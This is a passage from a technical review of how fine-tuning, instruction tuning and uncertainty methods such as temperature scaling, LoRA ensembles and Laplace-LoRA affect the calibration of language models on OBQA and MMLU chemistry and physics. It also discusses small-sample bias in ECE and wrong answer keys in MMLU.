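For text generation, *Confident in a Confidence Score* found no consistent harm from fine-tuning. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, calibration got worse in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). Calibration here means how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones. A model can become more overconfident without changing that ranking, so these findings don't contradict the MathVerse result.

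It is harder to say how much of the overconfidence in college chemistry and physics comes from fine-tuning on OBQA, because Samplawski and colleagues' tables for these exams leave out the untuned model. The nine methods they list were all applied to models after fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 27.4% in physics after plain fine-tuning, but the tables don't give its ECE before fine-tuning.

### Overconfidence from chat training

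The closest available comparison concerns an earlier stage of training, in which developers turn a base model, trained to predict text, into an assistant. This stage, called instruction or alignment tuning, uses example conversations and often human ratings of the model's responses. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The figures are ECE in percent.

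| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised ECE in every model they tested, by an average of 13 points, and that the chat template added almost 3 more. Accuracy also improved. They calculate ECE from the probabilities of all four options, not only the one the model picks, so their figures can't be compared with those for models fine-tuned on OBQA. They also report results for MMLU as a whole, without separate figures for chemistry or physics.

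Two possible reasons come from earlier research. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which score responses during training on human preferences, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which optimising for human preferences leads a model to neglect alternative answers that could be right. Neither applies to plain fine-tuning on OBQA, which uses no ratings.

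Other researchers have found similar damage, with some exceptions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning in various open models. They link a model's capacity for overconfidence to the size of its vocabulary and internal representations. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that ECE sometimes fell after alignment, for example in Llama 3 8B on MMLU's humanities subjects. But when they took confidence from the answer letters and used static calibration error, a stricter measure that checks the probabilities of all the options, calibration got worse for every model on every task, including MMLU's science and technology subjects. When they took confidence from the text of the options instead, calibration improved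 in a few cases. Alignment thus harmed calibration most consistently when confidence came from lettered answers, as in the OBQA experiments.

Some models in those experiments had probably gone through this stage already. Ziming Wang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and Samplawski and colleagues tested instruction-tuned image models on MathVerse and SLAKE. Samplawski and colleagues' text models may also have had chat training, because they list names such as "Qwen3-8B", and Qwen normally adds "Base" to the names of models without it. If so, some of the overconfidence they measured in chemistry and physics may have come from Qwen's own training.

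## How far can these measurements be trusted?

The college exams are short, and ECE tends to come out too high on short tests. On 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 11%, though chance can't explain an ECE near 30%. The published margins of error are too narrow. Some of the chemistry questions also have wrong answer keys.

### How many questions the models answered

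The OBQA test has 500 questions and the college exams have about 100 each, but slightly fewer seem to have been scored. An average accuracy over three runs on 100 questions must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. Wang and colleagues report averages that aren't, such as 40.62% in chemistry and 28.82% in physics. All their college accuracies are consistent with 96 questions per exam, and their OBQA accuracies are consistent with 496. Running the evaluation in batches of 8 or 16 questions and dropping an incomplete last batch would produce those totals.

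Samplawski and colleagues averaged over four runs. By the same reasoning, they used 100 questions in physics, 75 in chemistry, and between 97 and 99 in each of the other three subjects. Chemistry probably has fewer because the corrected version of MMLU leaves out faulty questions.

### Why ECE is too high on small tests

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 72% confidence and each really has a 72% chance of being right. On average 7.2 will be right, but in any one test the number might be six or nine. ECE counts a difference in either direction as calibration error, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

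For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap in a bin of $n$ answers is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each answer is right. The formula treats the bin's accuracy as normally distributed with variance $p(1-p)/n$. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) uses the same approximation to estimate the bias in ECE.

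If a model with zero true calibration error answers 100 questions, spread evenly over ten bins with $p(1-p) = 0.2$ in each, its expected ECE is 11.3%. With 500 questions, the expected ECE is 5.0%, and reducing it to 2% would take about 3,200 questions.

The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because chance then rarely reverses the direction of a gap. The table extends the example to models that are overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

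| True overconfidence | Expected ECE, 100 questions | Expected ECE, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30.2% | 30.0% |

Subtracting 11 points from every ECE on the college exams would therefore be wrong. The 27.4% for Qwen3-14B in physics after plain fine-tuning is probably close to its true error. At the low end, true errors of 0% and 10% lead to expected ECEs less than three points apart. The ECE from a single test also varies around its expected value. In the illustration, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE between about 6% and 17% on 95% of 100-question tests.

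Part of the rise in ECE from OBQA to the college exams comes from the exams having fewer questions. A model with a true calibration error of 5% on both would have a measured ECE of 6.5% on OBQA and 12.0% on the exams. This effect is a small part of the rise for plainly fine-tuned models, but it matters more once an uncertainty method has removed most of the overconfidence. With temperature scaling, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 3.1% on OBQA and 13.8% in physics, and chance could account for much of that difference.

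Real answers don't spread evenly over ten bins, which makes the two tests even less comparable. A calibrated model that is right 95% of the time on OBQA gives most of its answers with nearly full confidence, where $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. If it gives 400 answers at 99% confidence, 50 at 85% and 50 at 70%, its expected ECE is only about 1.2%. A calibrated model that is right 66% of the time in physics would have to give lower confidence much more often, so its expected ECE would stay near 10%.

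The results for Qwen3 are consistent with this. Across the nine methods and five model sizes that Samplawski and colleagues tested, the lowest ECE was 1.8% on OBQA, but 9.8% in chemistry and 10.8% in physics. Even the best methods may have left some miscalibration in the college subjects, but a perfectly calibrated model would also have an ECE of about this size on so few questions.

### Better ways to estimate calibration error

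Statisticians have known about this bias for some time. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of an image-recognition network. They measured its ECE on 200 examples with 15 equally wide bins, the usual choice in research on fine-tuned language models, and repeated the simulation a million times. The measured errors were consistently large, although the model's true calibration error was zero. Among the models they simulated, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated ones.

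The bias can also change which method looks best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the standard estimate may overstate calibration error by different amounts for different models. Roelofs and colleagues checked this on ten image-recognition models, using three ways of correcting each model's confidence, including temperature scaling. The correction that ranked best under standard ECE also ranked best under a more careful estimate for only three of the ten models.

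One remedy is to estimate the error that chance alone would produce and subtract it. According to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), this correction is largest for small bins that mix right and wrong answers, which describes most bins in a college exam. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected estimate can be slightly negative, but recommends it for testing whether a model is calibrated because the standard estimate rejects well-calibrated models too often.

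Changing the bins also helps. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. They also proposed a method that starts with few bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It chose the same correction as the careful estimate for seven of the ten models. Using fewer bins lowers the chance error (five bins instead of ten would reduce it from 11.3% to 8.0%), but wide bins can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out within them.

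NLL and the Brier score don't have this problem, because they are averages over questions and need no bins. They are still noisy on a short test, especially NLL. If each of Qwen3-14B's wrong answers in physics had an NLL of 4.6, as estimated earlier, its average NLL of 1.56 would have a standard error of about 0.2 from the choice of questions alone.

### What the ± figures leave out

Most results in these papers come with a ± figure, such as 66.5% ± 1.3 for Qwen3-14B's accuracy in physics. This figure measures how much the result varied between training runs with different random seeds. Every run was tested on the same questions, so the figure doesn't measure how much the result would change with different questions from the same subject.

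For example, Wang and colleagues report a chemistry accuracy of 44.79% ± 0.00 for Llama 2 trained with weight decay. This means all three runs got 43 of the 96 questions right. But an accuracy of 45% on 96 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 35% to 55%.

The same uncertainty affects ECE. If a model is overconfident throughout, an error of five points in its measured accuracy shifts its ECE by about five points. For Qwen3-14B in physics, the published ECE is 27.4% ± 1.1. Allowing for the choice of questions widens the range to roughly 18% to 37%, which is still far from zero. Averaging over more training runs wouldn't narrow that range much.

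Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the methods answer the same questions and so share some of the chance error. How much they share depends on how often their answers and probabilities differ, which the averages in the tables don't show. For Llama 2 in physics, Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% ± 0.9 for Laplace-LoRA and 18.3% ± 1.4 for BLoB. This 4.4-point difference is large compared with the ± figures, but about the size of the standard error from having only 96 questions.

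Researchers could settle such cases by resampling, which means drawing many sets of 96 questions from the original 96, with repeats allowed, and calculating the difference between the two methods on each set. If the sign of the difference often changed, 96 questions would be too few to show which method is better. Researchers could also pool the five subjects that Samplawski and colleagues used, which have about 470 questions in total.

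### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

A model can also look overconfident because the answer key is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In college chemistry, more than 20% of the questions they checked were faulty. They do not list college physics among the subjects with error rates above 10%.

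Many of the chemistry errors arose when MMLU's creators copied questions from textbooks and exams. If a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes ended up as option A, and the original option D was lost. In other cases, the answer key didn't match the source, and the reason is unknown. The experts agreed closely on which chemistry questions were faulty, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

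These errors are common enough to change results. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 53% in college chemistry and ranked 22nd. When Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors, its score rose to 76% and it tied for first place.

Wrong answer keys raise ECE because they lower measured accuracy without lowering confidence. Wang and colleagues used the original MMLU, where Llama 2 with plain fine-tuning had a chemistry accuracy of 40.6% and an ECE of 21.7%. If a fifth of the keys were wrong and the model never matched them, its accuracy on the sound questions would be 51%. If its confidence was also the same on sound and faulty questions, about ten points of its ECE would come from the wrong keys. This is close to a worst case, because the model would match some wrong keys by luck, and some faulty questions are unclear rather than wrongly keyed.

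Wrong answer keys should have little effect on the Qwen3 chemistry results, because Samplawski and colleagues used the corrected questions. The models' chemistry ECE after plain fine-tuning was still between 18% and 27%, so wrong keys can't be the main reason for their overconfidence there. However, the correction left only 75 questions, and in the illustration above, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of 13% on a test of that size.

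### Questions the model may have seen before

MMLU's questions came from freely available online sources, so some were probably in the text that models learned from before fine-tuning. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that had not seen the questions should rarely agree with a wrong key. They did not name chemistry among the subjects with this pattern.

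A model would usually answer a memorised question confidently and correctly, so the college exams may understate how overconfident it would be on science questions that are really new to it. MMLU and the older OBQA have both been public for years, so exposure to their questions may have lowered the ECE on both tests. Samplawski and colleagues suggest exposure is one reason fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy on several of the older datasets, but nobody has measured its effect on calibration in chemistry or physics.

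### Overconfident or underconfident?

A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. With Laplace-LoRA, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 15.2% on OBQA. In any bin, a model's overconfidence can't exceed the share of answers it gets wrong, because confidence can't go above 100%. Since 5.3% of all answers were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 5.3 points of the ECE, and at least 9.9 points must come from underconfidence.

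In physics, the same model and method had an accuracy of 68.0% and an ECE of 13.9%. Its average confidence could have been anywhere from 54% to 82%, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether the method corrected too little or too much. Papers could make this clear by reporting average confidence next to accuracy.

Plain fine-tuning clearly led to overconfidence rather than underconfidence, because Qwen3-14B's NLL in physics was worse than if it had given every option equal probability. An underconfident model would leave a fair amount of probability on the options it didn't pick, so its NLL couldn't be that bad.

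## How much do temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles achieve?

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number. In fine-tuned Qwen3 models, it cuts ECE on college chemistry and physics by a little under half on average. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one adapter with random parts switched off, changes ECE very little. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained adapters, usually helps more than dropout, but the benefit varies a lot between models.

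### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling adds a single number $T$, the temperature, to the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the scores and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The table shows the effect on a question whose four options have scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
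|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 16.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 23.8% | 14.5% | 11.3% |

Option A has the highest score at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The model therefore gives the same answers, and its accuracy doesn't change.

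The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no predictions were calibrated, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026). Temperature scaling became popular with neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that it was often the best of several corrections for image and document classifiers. Guo and colleagues also tested matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. With four options, matrix scaling requires fitting 20 numbers instead of one. It is harder to fit on a small set of questions, and it can change which option scores highest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes the model's answers.

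Temperature scaling also works without the raw scores. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the raw scores by $T$. At a temperature of 2, this means taking the square root of each probability before rescaling.

### Fitting the temperature

The temperature $T$ has to be fitted on questions the model did not train on. Samplawski and colleagues used a validation set, which for OBQA has 500 questions. They adjusted only $T$ to minimise the fine-tuned model's NLL on those questions, then used the same temperature for the college exams.

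This is an easy problem to solve. Mattei and Loureiro show that the NLL has a single lowest point if the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. At that point,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log p_n(\text{correct option}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log p_{n,i}$$

The left side is the model's actual NLL, and the right side is what its expected NLL would be if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident model's actual NLL is higher than its expected NLL, and raising the temperature makes the two equal. A similar method instead chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy.

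As in training, larger scores would keep lowering the NLL if the model made no mistakes. Qwen3-14B gets only about 27 of the 500 validation questions wrong if it is as accurate on them as on the OBQA test. If a model got none wrong, temperature scaling would make it more confident instead of less. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by not allowing temperatures below 1.

### Results in chemistry and physics

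Temperature scaling lowered ECE on both exams for all five Qwen3 models that Samplawski and colleagues tested. Each cell shows the result for plain fine-tuning, then the result after scaling. ECE is in percent.

| Parameters | Chemistry ECE | Physics ECE | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.5 → 15.2 | 37.9 → 19.3 | 1.65 → 1.21 | 1.98 → 1.41 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.0 → 12.7 | 25.6 → 18.3 | 1.14 → 1.00 | 1.65 → 1.31 |
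| 4 billion | 24.1 → 11.0 | 28.5 → 12.4 | 1.31 → 0.76 | 1.72 → 0.89 |
| 8 billion | 18.2 → 11.6 | 31.0 → 16.9 | 1.06 → 0.71 | 1.69 → 0.97 |
| 14 billion | 24.4 → 13.7 | 27.4 → 13.8 | 1.48 → 0.73 | 1.56 → 0.75 |

Accuracy is unchanged, so all of the improvement in NLL comes from better probabilities. In physics, all but the smallest model now had a lower NLL than equal probabilities on the four options would give. The largest model's NLL fell by about half in both subjects, because when it was wrong, it less often gave the correct option a probability close to zero.

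Calibration also improved in the other three subjects. For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 10.4% to 6.7% in biology, from 18.3% to 8.6% in computer science and from 23.4% to 11.9% in mathematics.

The exams are too short to measure the remaining miscalibration precisely. By the earlier estimates, chance could account for most or all of the remaining calibration error in chemistry. In physics, Qwen3-14B's ECE would correspond to about ten points of true overconfidence, and the 8-billion-parameter model's to somewhat more.

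### Why the correction tends to be too small

A temperature fitted on OBQA is chosen only to correct overconfidence on OBQA, where a strong model makes few mistakes. It still has a larger effect in physics, because the gaps between scores are smaller there even before scaling.

Suppose every OBQA question gets scores of 12, 6, 2 and 0, and every physics question gets scores half as large. Suppose also that the model is right on 94.4% of OBQA questions and 66% of physics questions.

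| Test | Scores | Accuracy | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 12, 6, 2, 0 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Physics | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 66% | 94.4% | 73.8% |

A temperature of 2 makes confidence match accuracy on OBQA. It lowers confidence by only five points there but by more than 20 in physics, where the model's overconfidence falls from 28 points to 8. Removing the remaining 8 points would take a temperature of about 2.5, but that value can't be determined from the OBQA questions.

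The results for Qwen3-14B look similar. Its confidence ceiling fell from 99.2% to 97.7% on OBQA and from 93.9% to 80.3% in physics, where its accuracy was 66.5%. Some of the remaining ECE could also come from chance or from underconfidence on certain questions.

Fitting the temperature on college physics questions instead would probably remove more of the error, but it would require labelled questions from the unfamiliar subject, and the test is meant to show what happens without them.

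### When the temperature comes from the wrong questions

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same source. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on data that broke this assumption, such as increasingly corrupted images. Temperature scaling worked well on data from the original source, but calibration got worse as the data changed. It worsened less with ensembles.

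The Qwen3 results agree with part of this, because ECE after temperature scaling was still higher in physics than on OBQA. But temperature scaling did better than ensembles of ten adapters in both chemistry and physics, at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues recommend it over Bayesian methods when the only aim is a well-calibrated classifier.

This good result depends on the model being overconfident on the held-out questions as well. Otherwise, temperature scaling can make calibration worse, as it did for one model on Circuit Logic. Samplawski and colleagues trained models on 10,000 logical circuits written as formulas, then tested them on circuits drawn as diagrams. For Qwen3-4B, scaling raised ECE on the diagrams from 26.6% to 29.3%, and NLL also got worse. The model's ECE on new formulas was only 2.5% before scaling, so there was little overconfidence to correct. The fitted temperature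 was probably slightly below 1, which would have made the model more confident on the diagrams too. For the other three sizes, ECE changed by about one point at most.

Winogrande is further evidence that the choice of held-out questions matters. Its test set has 1,267 questions, enough to keep the chance error to about 3%. After training on 640 questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 22.7%, which temperature scaling lowered only to 12.6%. When the training set had 10,234 questions, scaling raised Qwen3-8B's ECE slightly, from 5.3% to 5.8%, and it also raised ECE in the other four models. The held-out questions came from Winogrande's extra-large training set. If they were easier than the test questions, the fitted temperatures would have been too low, which would explain both results.

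### What averaging does to confidence

Dropout and ensembles produce several sets of probabilities for each question and average them. If $p_{m,i}$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to option $i$, the final probability is

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,i}$$

Suppose three adapters give option A probabilities of 97%, 90% and 35%. The average is 74%, well below the confidence of the first two adapters. If the probabilities were instead 97%, 96% and 95%, the average would be 96%, so averaging would barely reduce confidence, even if A were wrong.

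Averaging the adapters' predictions gives a confidence below their average confidence only when they pick different options. In the first example, suppose the third adapter gives B 60%. The three adapters' confidences are then 97%, 90% and 60%, which average 82%. The combined prediction has a confidence of 74%, eight points lower, because the third adapter picked B instead of A.

Temperature scaling, in contrast, reduces confidence even when every adapter would give the same wrong answer.

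### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero at each step, so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally switched off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and averaging several predictions, each with different numbers set to zero. They showed that this can roughly approximate averaging over a posterior.

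Samplawski and colleagues trained each adapter with a dropout rate of 10% and averaged ten predictions for every test question. The table shows how much dropout and ensembles changed ECE, in percentage points, compared with plain fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Chemistry, dropout | Chemistry, ensemble | Physics, dropout | Physics, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.8 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
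| 1.7 billion | −2.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 billion | −0.2 | −5.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 8 billion | −0.4 | −1.8 | +0.9 | −2.8 |
| 14 billion | −1.2 | −8.0 | −1.2 | −9.2 |

Dropout never changed ECE by more than 2.6 points, and in one case ECE went up. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose chemistry ECE was 30.9% with dropout and 32.5% without it. Its NLL was 1.91 in both cases.

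A likely reason is that the ten predictions are too similar. They all come from one trained adapter, and dropout affects only that adapter, not the much larger frozen model. If small random changes to the adapter rarely change the chosen answer, averaging has little effect.

### Ensembles of adapters

The ensembles of ten adapters that Samplawski and colleagues tested take ten times as much training and storage as a single adapter.

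Ensembles helped unevenly in both chemistry and physics. In chemistry, they lowered ECE by two to eight points, with no steady trend across model sizes. In physics, the confidence ceiling fell by less than three points in each of the four smaller models, which suggests that their ten adapters nearly always picked the same answers.

The ensemble for Qwen3-14B did much better, with an ECE of 16.4% in chemistry and 18.2% in physics. However, it was slightly less accurate than the single adapter in all five college subjects. In biology, for example, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.7%. Averaging similar models usually maintains or improves accuracy, so the adapters in this ensemble may have been weaker than the single adapter. If they were also less confident individually, some of the improvement in ECE would not come from their disagreement with each other.

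Llama 3.1 8B benefited more than any of the Qwen3 models. Shi and colleagues found that an ensemble lowered its ECE in chemistry from 32.5% to 18.9%, though the result varied widely between runs (±6 points). NLL fell from 1.91 to 1.40, which is still no better than giving every option equal probability.

Ensembles performed strongly in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, in contrast to these mixed results. One possible reason is that their ensembles contained whole networks, each trained from scratch. LoRA adapters share a frozen model that already contains nearly all the relevant knowledge of chemistry and physics. If one adapter gives a wrong answer because of that model, the others will often give the same one.

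### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

An average of 50% for each of two options can arise in very different ways. Two adapters might both give each option 50%, or one might be certain of A and the other certain of B. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, used two measures to separate these cases. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

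$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_i \bar{p}_i \log \bar{p}_i$$

The disagreement, or mutual information, is what remains after subtracting the average entropy of the individual adapters:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The total uncertainty is 0.69 in both examples. The disagreement is zero when both adapters are unsure and 0.69 when they are certain of different answers.

Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, and tested them on MMLU's science and technology subjects. They looked most closely at the adapters after three passes through the training questions, when the loss on held-out questions was lowest. At that point, many of the wrong answers in science and technology had high total uncertainty but low disagreement between adapters, meaning that each adapter was unsure and all five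 gave similar probabilities.

Researchers usually call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric and attribute it to ambiguity in the question, an explanation that doesn't fit exam questions with one correct answer. Balabanov and Linander also apply the term to questions that a model understands but can't work out, such as the square root of 123456789. Adding more adapters of the same kind would reveal little more uncertainty about such a question.

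Disagreement between the adapters grew with further training, and by the sixth pass it had risen more for wrong answers in science and technology than for right ones. In the later passes, the ensemble's loss on new CommonsenseQA questions was much lower than a single adapter's, because the adapters had become more confident in different answers. Averaging helped most after the individual adapters had started to overfit. When the adapters were trained on MMLU questions instead, the ensemble did about as well as a single adapter.

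The Mistral adapters were trained with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from the original weights, which may be why so many of their wrong answers came with high uncertainty. The four smaller Qwen3 models also showed little sign of disagreement in physics, but their adapters were much too confident, and averaging left most of that overconfidence.

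## Can uncertainty be added to an adapter after training?

Yes, and adding it usually lowers calibration error in unfamiliar subjects. Two methods, Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), start from one finished adapter, estimate how much its weights could vary, and average the predictions over that range. Both lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in college chemistry and physics for all five Qwen3 models. But Laplace-LoRA can make a model's confidence far too low on familiar questions, and TFB leaves much of the overconfidence in place.

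### Averaging over a posterior

An ensemble counts each of its adapters equally. A Bayesian average weights every possible adapter $\Delta$ by its posterior probability, which Bayes' rule gives as

$$P(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \Delta)\,P(\Delta)$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability the adapter gives to the correct answers in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the adapter's weights were before training.

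In the earlier example, three adapters gave option A probabilities of 97%, 90% and 35%, and the plain average was 74%. If the adapters' posterior probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, the Bayesian average would be 82.5%.

An adapter has millions of weights, so nobody can calculate this average exactly. Researchers instead replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian. They then draw several adapters from it and average their predictions, as in an ensemble.

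The methods differ mainly in how they choose the width of the Gaussian. A narrow Gaussian gives almost the same predictions as the original adapter, and a very wide one gives predictions close to guessing.

### How Laplace-LoRA works

Laplace-LoRA centres the Gaussian on the trained weights $\hat\Delta$ and takes its width from the shape of the training loss around them. If a small change to a weight raises the loss sharply, the data determine that weight precisely. If the loss hardly changes, many other values would fit about as well. The covariance matrix of the Gaussian is

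$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $F$ measures the curvature of the loss and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, a Gaussian around zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. For a single weight with $\lambda = 100$ and a curvature of 9,900, the standard deviation is 0.01. If the training data had no bearing on the weight, its curvature would be zero and its standard deviation 0.1, the same as in the prior.

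Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix for $F$. It sums products of gradients over the training questions, averaged over the model's predicted distribution of answers. For about 6 million adapter weights, the full matrix would have about 36 trillion entries, so they ignore correlations between layers and approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

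For an $A$ matrix of 8 by 4,096, the full block would have about a billion entries. The two smaller matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096 and 8 by 8. The larger one is still as big as a frozen attention matrix, so Yang and colleagues store only a low-rank approximation of it. They also tried the simpler method of ignoring all correlations between weights, but it didn't improve calibration consistently.

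The next step turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about scores. Laplace-LoRA treats the scores $f(x)$ as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\Delta$:

$$f_\Delta(x) \approx f_{\hat\Delta}(x) + J(x)\,(\Delta - \hat\Delta)$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each option's score changes with each weight. The scores then have a Gaussian distribution too, centred on the original scores, with covariance

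$$\Lambda(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^T$$

Finally, the method draws many sets of scores from this distribution, applies the softmax to each set and averages the probabilities.

Unlike temperature scaling, which uses one number for every question, $\Lambda(x)$ varies with the question. A physics question should get a wide spread of scores if its answer depends on adapter weights that the school-science questions left uncertain. But the method treats the billions of frozen weights as exactly known, so the spread may be small when a wrong answer comes from the frozen model and hardly depends on the adapter.

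### Why a wider spread lowers confidence

Suppose a question has two options and A's score is 3 points higher than B's. The softmax gives A a probability of 95.3%. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4, a gap one standard deviation higher (7) gives A 99.9%, and a gap one standard deviation lower (−1) gives A 26.9%. Confidence can fall much further than it can rise, so averaging lowers it. The table shows the averages over the whole distribution and the temperature that would have the same effect.

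| Standard deviation of the gap | Average probability of A | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 93.1% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 75.3% | 2.7 |

Only uncertainty about the gap between the two scores affects A's probability. If both scores were very uncertain but always moved by the same amount, A would keep its 95.3%. Yang and colleagues tested faster formulas that ignore such correlations and found that drawing samples with the full covariance worked better.

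### The original results on Llama 2

The unfamiliar subjects in Yang and colleagues' experiment were computer science, engineering, law and health, not college chemistry or physics. In the first version of the experiment, they trained on all the training questions and chose $\lambda$ with a formula that estimates how well the prior and the model together explain the training data. In the second, they held out a fifth of the training questions and used them to pick the best point in training, then to fit both $\lambda$ and the temperature. The figures are ECE in percent.

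| Test set | All data: plain | All data: Laplace | Held-out data: plain | Held-out data: temperature | Held-out data: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 16.1 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 25.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Law | 35.2 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |

In the first version, Laplace-LoRA cut ECE by about half in computer science and health and by about a third in engineering and law. NLL also improved in every subject, but computer science (1.35) was the only one where it was better than the 1.39 obtained by giving every answer option equal probability.

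The second version is a fairer test, because temperature scaling needs held-out questions. The plain model was already much better calibrated in this version, probably in large part because of the choice of stopping point. Laplace-LoRA did better than temperature scaling in computer science and engineering and slightly worse in law and health. Temperature scaling varied by about five or six points between training runs in these subjects. Yang and colleagues report zero variation for Laplace-LoRA on every unfamiliar test, which suggests those figures come from a single run.

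They also tested a variant that needs less computation because it treats only the adapter on the output layer as uncertain. In the first version of the experiment, it hardly improved on plain fine-tuning in most subjects, with an ECE of 33.6% in law. With $\lambda$ fitted on held-out questions, its ECE in law was 15.7%, eight points lower than the full method's, and its ECE in the other three subjects was no higher than the full method's. How $\lambda$ was chosen therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as how many layers the posterior covered.

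### How Training-Free Bayesianization works

TFB also centres a Gaussian on the trained weights. It adds random noise to the adapter and looks for the largest amount that leaves performance on familiar questions almost unchanged, instead of measuring curvature. This requires only repeated runs of the model, without gradients.

The first step rewrites the adapter without changing what it does. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix $B$ into three parts:

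$$B = U\,\text{diag}(d)\,V^T$$

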